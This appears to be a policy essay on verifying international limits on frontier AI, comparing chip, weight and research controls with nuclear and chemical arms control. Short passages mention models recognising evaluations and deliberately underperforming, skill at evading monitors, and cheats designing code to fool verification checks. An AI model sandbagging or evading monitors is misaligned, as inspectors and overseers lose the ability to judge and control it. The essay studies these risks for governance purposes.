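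Kaplan thinks that shift of effort would itself be dangerous, because reinforcement learning is more likely to make a model behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to keep AI under control could therefore push companies toward the riskier method. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter successors despite the cap.

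Kaplan also warns that a company could make its loss figure worse without weakening the model. In the example above, suppose that Model B's developer trained it to give "Water" a probability of 0.001 and changed nothing else. Its perplexity would rise from 2.0 to about 8.2, far worse than Model A's, though Model B would still predict every other token better. Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z, which would be nearly as useful as before but have infinite perplexity. Auditors would catch that, but to catch subtler versions they would need access to the training data and methods, and some changes would have honest reasons.

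Even honest companies might get figures that are not comparable. Suppose another company's software split the same sentence into six tokens and its model gave the whole sentence the same probability as Model B did. That model's perplexity would be about 1.6, because the formula averages over more steps. Measuring per character would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts. Mowshowitz is less confident, because companies also differ in their training data and methods.

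Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies under a perplexity limit would keep discovering better ways to train models and hold them in reserve. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, these discoveries could quickly make up much of the lost time, and in the meantime a rival might steal them. A company in that position resembles Iran with its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider set of rules, because delay is useful even if some faster progress follows. This seems right if companies treat the limit as a first step, but not if a perplexity agreement becomes a reason to put off limits on anything else.

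Kaplan's alternative is to track three more things alongside loss: the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are close to deception and automated research, which are candidates for the list of controlled abilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead records how much of the company's own AI research is done by AI. The company also reports how well people oversee its agents and how it divides up its computing power, and it plans to let several outside organisations place evaluators on its premises. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

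Recording what AI does is easier than proving what it could do, because a company has logs. An inspector could check them much as the IAEA checks a nuclear plant's accounting records. People would still argue over definitions. If a researcher asks an agent for ten experiments, runs the two that look promising and writes up one, the company could reasonably credit either the researcher or the agent with most of the work.

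## Algorithms and model weights, which can be copied

Logs may show who did a piece of AI research, but not who else now has the result. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem because matter cannot be copied, so stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts of the store it came from.

Suppose an AI company kept the same kind of account for a trained model. If it starts the year with one copy of the weights and a thief copies the file, the company still has one copy at the end of the year, so the account balances. Even if the company later discovers the theft, it cannot undo it, because police who find the stolen file cannot know how many other copies exist.

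### What the holder can skip

An algorithm in AI is a method for building or running a model, such as a way of arranging the network or adjusting its weights. Someone who has the algorithm can skip the experiments that led to it, but must still buy chips, gather data and train a model. Scher notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. An employee who changes jobs can take them to a new employer from memory.

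Anyone who has a model's weights can skip the research, data collection and training needed to produce it. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, after a training run that MIRI estimates used about 5×10^24 FLOP. Repeating that run would take about ten years on sixteen H100 chips, the largest group MIRI would leave unmonitored. Anyone with a fast internet connection can download the weights in an hour or two.

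Highly enriched uranium saves its holder a similar amount of work, so comparing weights to an intermediate product is reasonable. But a bomb uses up its uranium, whereas a thief who steals one copy of the weights can make more for every ally. Running a model also takes much less equipment than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on sixteen H100s.

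The size of the weights helps a company guard them, because limits on outgoing traffic can make copying slow. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, but about three months at one megabit a second. Anthropic announced similar limits in May 2025. They are the closest AI equivalent to a radiation detector at a plant gate, though Scher doubts that any company's security would hold against a well-equipped state. The limits also wouldn't stop someone from sending out an algorithm small enough to fit in an email.

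A rival can copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In a method called distillation, the rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

### Weights that anyone can download

Many companies publish their weights, so no one needs to steal them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each major open-weight model's release and the first time a publicly available closed model had scored as high. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

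Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a wider gap for hacking and related abilities. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Controlling the weights of the best public models seems to delay the spread of their abilities by a few months.

Nuclear history has no equivalent to the open release of model weights. No state has ever offered bomb material to anyone who wanted it, and if one had, the first few buyers would have exhausted the supply. An AI agreement could cover only weights not yet published, and each month of delay adds stronger models to those that no one can recall.

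Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open model releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. Someone who downloads one of these models can run it and train it further, but may not know how to build its successor.

Governments have so far left open-weight models mostly alone. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that open-weight models from American companies are also exempt from the government's voluntary safety review.

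MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks that exempting these models is a mistake, and that a ban on models that fail a review could work. Critics usually object that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only people who obey the law. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. Bans on guns and on child sexual abuse material are also imperfect, but governments still find them worthwhile.

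That answer is good for making misuse rarer but poor for MIRI's purpose, since a single group that kept a copy could go on working from it.

### Treaties that share knowledge and laws that hide it

The chemical and nuclear treaties do not try to keep science secret. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for permitted purposes, and the NPT contains a similar promise about peaceful nuclear energy. The Convention bans helping somebody make poison gas, but not knowing how to make it. Aum Shinrikyo's chemists could learn about sarin from published work, but had much more trouble producing it in quantity.

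In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about making nuclear weapons and fissile material secret by default, whatever its source, including a private citizen's own work. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it.

Nobody knows whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had put it together from unclassified sources and interviews. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article.

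Export controls also cover some technical data. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The rules do not cover material that is already public. According to Just Security, officials designed them for single transfers between known parties, while an AI model can continuously produce new technical information for anonymous users.

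MIRI cites the old export controls on encryption software as a precedent, but their history is not encouraging. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996, the year the government took most commercial encryption off its list of munitions.

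In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, so a company could have avoided the requirement by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department tried a different method and ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals away from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. By September, Anthropic was again offering a Fable model to the public. The order's legal basis is doubtful because a customer who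 sends a prompt and reads the reply never sees the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with the rules on ordinary software, which don't treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert could reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.

### What nuclear secrecy stopped

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb despite the project's secrecy, and the first bomb the Soviets tested, in 1949, was a close copy. Most estimates are that this saved them a year or two. In 1964 Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory thought credible.

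Enrichment technology was harder to reconstruct, so its secrets were more valuable. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Urenco's Almelo plant translating German documents on a new centrifuge. His colleague Frits Veerman saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned their employer, which did little. Urenco still had its documents when Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975.

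Pakistan took roughly another ten years to make weapons-grade uranium. Khan's later customers did worse. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts in 1987 and announced its first enriched uranium in 2006. Libya bought a whole programme, including drawings of a Chinese warhead, but had few engineers who could use it. When it gave up the programme in December 2003, many of its centrifuge parts were still in crates.

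In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. The seizure helped bring down A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. Its technical knowledge was harder to recover. Investigators found electronic weapon designs on computers belonging to a Swiss family of engineers in the network. The Swiss government destroyed those files, but nobody could say whether other copies existed.

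So secrecy delayed people who also lacked factories, and intelligence agencies could find the factories and their parts. A stolen algorithm is much like Khan's drawings, because its holder still needs thousands of chips to train a leading model. Someone who steals weights has a model that is already trained. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across a border is fairly easy to notice, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading after its developer releases it.

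Hendrycks and colleagues accept this difference, and would protect weights like other state secrets, through better security inside companies.

### MIRI's case for restricting research

MIRI concedes that banning research is "normally a bad idea", but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban because continued research could defeat a limit on compute in three ways. Steady gains in efficiency would gradually weaken the limit, though officials could watch this happening. A sudden gain at least as large as the one from the transformer might come with little warning. Researchers might also succeed with a different paradigm, such as AI modelled closely on the brain, which would probably need so little compute that inspectors would not be monitoring the machines it used.

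The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. A research division would sort this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research, which nobody may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal. The version in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

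Chip inspections could not enforce such a ban, because many experiments use few chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and MIRI would let anyone keep sixteen. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more chips, which inspectors could find more easily.

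Inspectors would therefore have to watch people, which MIRI thinks is possible because so few can do the work. It counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models and, allowing for firms that publish no contributor lists, estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. A wider count would include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences.

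American and Chinese officials would interview these researchers, and the researcher's own government could watch for misconduct. They would also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they had less reason to sell their skills.

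Whistleblowers would get anonymous channels, protection from dismissal, and asylum for themselves and their families. Scher suggests also paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Nuclear history supports this part of the plan. Veerman later lost his job, and Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret plant in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Nothing in the NPT or the safeguards system protects people like him.

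Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present level. If progress slowed in proportion, even a cut to 10 per cent would make MIRI's hundredfold margin on compute last about forty years instead of about four. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers would pursue the best ideas first.

### Objections to restricting research

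Many scientists would object to any ban on publishing and teaching. MIRI replies that its restrictions are narrow, and that biologists accepted something similar at the Asilomar conference in 1975, when they agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But it is much harder to tell which AI research matters than it was for the Asilomar scientists to say which organisms worried them. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper about translating languages, and an official applying MIRI's exemption for particular applications might well have allowed it.

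A government could also use the checks on people to watch its critics. MIRI replies that superintelligence in private hands would be worse, because it might give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology ever made. This persuades only readers who already think superintelligence is close, since everyone else would be under surveillance without expecting the benefit. Scher himself names political repression and the suppression of legitimate research as major risks. However, MIRI's agreement would require less surveillance than the website's version, which would monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

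A ban could hurt safety research too. The website's treaty would allow exceptions for safety evaluations, by a two-thirds vote of its council, and invites governments to fund work on keeping AI under control. This may not be enough, because safety work often makes models more capable. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT successful. MIRI would accept losing some safety research to gain time. It thinks present methods are so weak that using them for a few more years while models grow stronger would not make anyone safe.

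The most damaging objection is that AI systems now do part of the research themselves. Interviews and whistleblowers can expose research done by people, but a model has no colleagues who might report it, and its owner can run many copies in a small room. Scher sees one advantage in that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. He suggests screening what models do on declared chips and preventing anyone from training a model good enough to automate research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of its training data.

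Neither measure affects a model that people have already downloaded. MIRI argued in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously strong enough to matter. But the best open-weight models of December 2026 match closed ones from about three months earlier, so if closed models can soon do most AI research alone, open-weight ones probably will before long. A secret project now needs both expert researchers and chips. Scher writes that it would then need only the chips.

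## Verification and the incentives to accept it

If secret AI projects come to need only chips and no human experts, an agreement will depend on inspectors who can find the chips and check what they compute. Nuclear arms control has long experience of inspection, and many people who write about AI draw on it. Panda and McKeon (2026) point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that these writers often merge two kinds of nuclear verification that serve different purposes.

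### Civil plants and rival arsenals

The IAEA checks that civil nuclear programmes stay civil. Its inspectors answer to no single government, and most of the countries they visit have promised not to have nuclear weapons.

Treaties between nuclear powers have a different purpose, because both sides keep weapons and each wants to know whether the other is respecting a shared limit. The inspectors often come from the rival government, which judges the results for itself. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Americans X-rayed large containers leaving a Russian missile factory while Russians checked a factory in Utah. Other agreements rely on remote monitoring, such as the test ban's network.

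An "IAEA for AI" would therefore do only part of what a ban on superintelligence needs. It would suit a country that rents out data centres and has agreed not to train large models in them. But the IAEA does not inspect the American and Russian arsenals, and a limit on American and Chinese training runs would be closer to a missile treaty, in which each side has to convince the other. MIRI's draft would give both jobs to one organisation.

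Such a mixture has one small precedent. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects them too. Neither country had a bomb to give up, which made the arrangement much easier than one between the two leading AI powers would be.

### Correct and complete

An IAEA inspector wants to know whether a country's declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material and plants match their description, and complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. Iraq's declarations in the 1980s were mostly correct but badly incomplete.

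The correctness of a country's declaration is easier to check than its completeness, because the inspector has a list to work from. To establish completeness, she must show that nothing undeclared exists anywhere in the country. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges for AI agreements.

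For chips, the two questions look much as they do for uranium. If a company declares 50,000 H100s in one building, inspectors can count them, but they also need to know that there is no second building. Training runs are harder, because the same chip can do declared work on Monday and forbidden work on Tuesday. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore adapt the IAEA's scheme into four tasks:

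1. Check that each declared training run happened as the developer described it.
2. Check that the declared model, data and code obey the rules.
3. Check that the declared chips did no large undeclared work.
4. Check that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips.

Tasks 1 and 2 concern correctness, and tasks 3 and 4 concern completeness. A cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations of the first three kinds but only 20 per cent of hidden chip stocks, a careful cheat would hide chips and face a 20 per cent risk of being caught.

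Inspectors could do task 1 by sampling. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals during training, and inspectors would repeat some randomly chosen intervals on their own chips to see whether the results matched. If the developer had faked 5 per cent of the intervals, the chance that 60 random checks would include at least one fake is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. In a run of 10,000 intervals, those checks would repeat less than 1 per cent of the work. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat might design code and data to fool such partial checks, and nobody yet has reliable tests for that.

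Inspectors cannot detect undeclared runs by sampling declared ones, so task 3 requires accounting. They would estimate how much a site had computed, perhaps from its electricity use, and subtract the declared work. A site with 100,000 H100s running half the time does about 2.6×10^26 FLOP in a month. A standard error of 1 per cent in the estimate would be 2.6×10^24 FLOP, more than twice the size at which MIRI wants to prohibit runs. Under the standard that applies to plutonium at Rokkasho, inspectors could reliably detect only discrepancies of about 8.6×10^24 FLOP or more.

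Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s would perform about 10^25 FLOP in two months, ten times MIRI's limit. Their methods would therefore suit a treaty for monitoring the most advanced projects much better than one as strict as MIRI's.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification in case one method fails. Each layer could in principle perform all four tasks, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

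| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and keep signed records of their work | Inspectors must trust the chip's maker, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
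| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total computation and repeat samples of it | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Officials question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

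The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soon, but they will weaken if AI systems replace the staff. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Taps and meters help only with chips that inspectors know about, so fewer than six layers cover hidden chips.

Ansari reviewed twenty hardware methods in April 2026 and rated how ready each was. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse electricity monitoring are usable now. Software can also use power use and network traffic to tell AI training from other work. It was right 95 per cent of the time in tests across ten kinds of model, but nobody in those tests was disguising the training, and no one has systematically measured how well the software works against deliberate evasion.

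The methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that record how many operations it performs, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. One design for a secure meter would take up less than 1 per cent of the chip's area, but no working prototype exists. Ansari fears that a few companies' dominance of chip-making could be over by the time such devices are developed and installed.

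He would settle for hardware that reveals tampering, since preventing tampering is much harder. IAEA seals work this way, as other governments saw when North Korea cut them in 2002.

### Judging an abler system

A laboratory can measure the level of enrichment from a wipe of an enrichment plant's wall, even if the plant's engineers are far more skilled than the inspectors. Inspectors can also count chips or read a power meter without matching the skill of the people they inspect. Rost argues that judging an AI's capabilities is different, because the inspector may have to be as capable as the system under inspection.

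The difficulty is in drawing out a model's abilities. Inspectors have to think of the right task, get the model to perform as well as it can and recognise what it has done. They will not test for a kind of cyberattack they have never imagined. Models can also recognise evaluations, with up to 80 per cent accuracy in work that Rost cites, and might deliberately underperform.

Rost puts the point a little too strongly, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Software can verify a mathematical proof its users could never have written, and running a break-in tool shows whether it can open the target computer. A less capable inspector can therefore often confirm an ability that a model displays, but a capability limit requires her to confirm that the model lacks an ability, which she cannot do. Other AI systems could help her search, but then she would have to trust them as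 well. This difficulty is a reason for an international body to keep measuring computing power, even though a fixed limit on it goes out of date.

### What an inspector learns by accident

Governments might keep inspectors out even if the technology worked perfectly, because inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though they could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply that way than through an arms race. Fear of cheating does not fully explain it, since a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. But an inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it.

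A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating. If we leave out the lower value that states put on future gains, Coe and Vaynman's condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitors catch it, S is the benefit of the deal, G is the gain from having the weapon and k is the cost of the secret work. The left side is what the cheater can expect to lose through discovery, which happens if monitors notice the work or if it succeeds and everyone sees the result.

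With illustrative values of 20 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, monitors need to catch secret work only about 5 per cent of the time if it has a 5 per cent chance of success in each period. They need to catch it 44 per cent of the time if that chance is 20 per cent, and 79 per cent of the time if it is 30 per cent. A state that can break out quickly therefore needs much closer watching, and a large data centre could exceed MIRI's limit in hours.

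A state will also refuse inspections that reveal so much that the other side would gain by attacking or by building more arms. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the state will accept, no deal is possible.

Iraq had suspended its work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission, but failed to limit armies.

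AI data centres resemble both cases. The largest are hard to hide, like battleships. But to learn what a data centre is computing, an inspector has to get close to model weights, algorithms, customers' data and perhaps intelligence work.

Cryptography might let one government prove to another that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the code. The first government could run an agreed program on its private data and show the other the result, with proof that the program ran correctly, as Lawfare explains.

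From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments that would measure plutonium from dismantled weapons and display only a red or green light, so that inspectors would not learn the weapons' design. The three never used them in a real inspection. For AI, Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic, using chips that keep each party's data private. Baker and colleagues expect that a skilled attacker could break into current versions of this technology.

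### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic readings were not always enough to distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

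In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, treats this episode as a warning. No scientist had calculated that three visits were too few or that seven were enough. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley expects the same argument over AI, and thinks that progress on one part of the verification problem can make another part worse.

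Suppose China agreed to report the computing done at its largest data centres. Better AI tools would help American analysts spot an undeclared training run in the figures, but might also let them work out how often a Chinese laboratory runs experiments or how reliable China's chips are. China would therefore release less data. American officials would then be less sure of its compliance, and opponents of the treaty in Washington would cite these doubts to demand more access, which would increase Chinese fears of spying. China would also have to consider what future tools could extract from data it had already handed over.

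Opponents of an arms control agreement can always find a doubt about verification to cite. During the test-ban debates, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about digging, geology and secrecy, and critics chose the assumptions that suited them. Hidden chips and better algorithms would give opponents of an AI agreement similar doubts to cite.

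Daley's argument is a forecast, since no AI treaty exists to test it. Nuclear history also includes cases where better relations or techniques made agreement easier. Coe and Vaynman find that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible because negotiators came to see inspections as less dangerous to their security. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later the two countries' 1974 treaty limiting underground tests took effect.

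Daley recommends early joint testing, with agreed cheating scenarios and measurements of what information each method leaks. He hopes this would slow the cycle of suspicion, though not stop it. Scientists spent two decades designing the test ban's monitoring system, a pace far too slow for AI.

### What states received in return

Panda and McKeon conclude that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. Recent trends support this conclusion. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that New START, the last binding agreement that opened American and Russian strategic forces to mutual verification, expired on 5 February 2026.

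States that accepted inspection usually got something for it. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons gained access to civil nuclear technology, and Rost thinks this exchange helps explain why they have accepted safeguards for more than fifty years. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, when Canada and the United States were making ratification a condition of help with its power reactors. The Chemical Weapons Convention protected members' trade. The American chemical industry lobbied the Senate to approve the convention in 1997, warning that staying outside could cost companies up to $600 million a year in sales.

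Countries also gained restraint from their rivals. Argentina could stop worrying about a Brazilian bomb, and Brazil about an Argentine one.

An AI agreement could offer technology too. The leading countries might give others access to their best models if those countries agree not to train their own. Baker and colleagues include such sharing among the promises that inspectors could check. Sharing a model would be safer for the supplier than exporting a reactor, because customers can use it over the internet without holding its weights. Canada could not take back the plutonium that India made in a Canadian-supplied reactor, but a company can cut off a customer's access to a model in seconds. Many governments would hesitate to depend on such an offer for the same reason.

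The United States and China already have models, so they would gain nothing from being offered access. Each would gain only the other's restraint, and would have to give up a lot in return. Chemical companies could accept limits on nerve agents because they hardly sold any, whereas a limit on advanced AI would restrict what AI companies most want to sell. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, adds that the two countries are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy, which arms control was never designed to limit.

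This also weakens the optimistic side of Coe and Vaynman's theory. In their model, a deal creates a benefit to share because both sides save what they would have spent on arms. Governments earn no income from missiles, but companies expect to earn a great deal from better AI, so an agreement to stop developing it would sacrifice income as well as save money.

The bargain would be harder still if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others permanently. Daley concedes that the leader would then have little reason to give its rivals even a warning. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives arguments for and against the possibility of such dominance. A sudden breakthrough could catch China unprepared, but if progress took months or years, China would probably notice in time to respond. Even a superintelligence might struggle to disable a rival's nuclear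 weapons before the rival acted. Restraint is most plausible if both governments doubt that a lead would last.

### A weapon with no substitute

There is no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The main agreements of the past century all left them something else to rely on.

| Agreement | What it restricted | What the major powers still had |
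|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships | Cruisers and submarines |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles | The threat of retaliation |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of certain ranges | Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft |
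| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons | Conventional and nuclear weapons |

West Germany and Japan gave up the option of building nuclear weapons and relied on American protection instead. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

The Baruch Plan is the closest parallel to a ban on superintelligence. The United States offered to give up a decisive weapon that the Soviet Union did not yet have, but only after international controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan.

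MIRI would let people keep today's AI, which might serve as a kind of substitute for more advanced systems. But a government would settle for weaker AI only if it felt sure that its rival had nothing stronger, which again depends on inspection.

### Shared danger and early warning

Supporters of a ban reply that superintelligence would not be a usable weapon. If nobody can control it, the country that builds it loses along with everyone else, and no government needs a substitute for a weapon that would destroy its owner. On this view, G in Coe and Vaynman's condition is negative, and a state that understood the danger would not be tempted to cheat.

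The reply is sound if both governments are nearly certain of the danger. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent might still race, especially if he expects his rival to do so. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe scare can produce quick cooperation, and suggest that a near miss with AI could do the same. But the quarrel over three or seven inspections took place only months after the Cuban crisis, and the two governments agreed to ban only the kinds of test that both could detect without visits.

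Daley suggests a smaller bargain, in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Both could keep training, but each would be less likely to be surprised and so would have less reason for a costly emergency response. Reports would have to arrive quickly, because one that comes after a rival has trained and copied a model is too late to be a warning.

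A similar nuclear agreement has lasted since 1988, when Washington and Moscow promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Russia said it would keep giving that notice even when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Notice of this kind would not satisfy anyone who thinks the next large training run could be fatal, unless governments were ready to act on it. But it could give both countries practice with the instruments that a stricter treaty would need.

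Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on AI can hold indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve, even with a full verification system. They see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences against new AI abilities before those abilities spread.

### Rules at home

LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, and should come first. Nuclear safeguards partly support this view, since each state under a comprehensive safeguards agreement must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that system's findings. Similarly, a government that cannot verify its own companies' training runs has little evidence to give foreign inspectors.

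Domestic law would also address a danger that has less to do with foreign rivals, which is that one person at an AI company can decide to release a model. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. The effects of releasing a model are slower and less direct.

Starting with domestic laws is difficult because companies and legislators often oppose strict rules by arguing that China would pull ahead. This opposition can block the laws that a treaty would depend on. Legislatures might avoid this by first requiring only reporting and inspection, which cost companies much less than a limit on training, and leaving the limits to a treaty that also binds their competitors.

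Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which sets no common limits. According to The Next Web, neither the United States nor China signed it.
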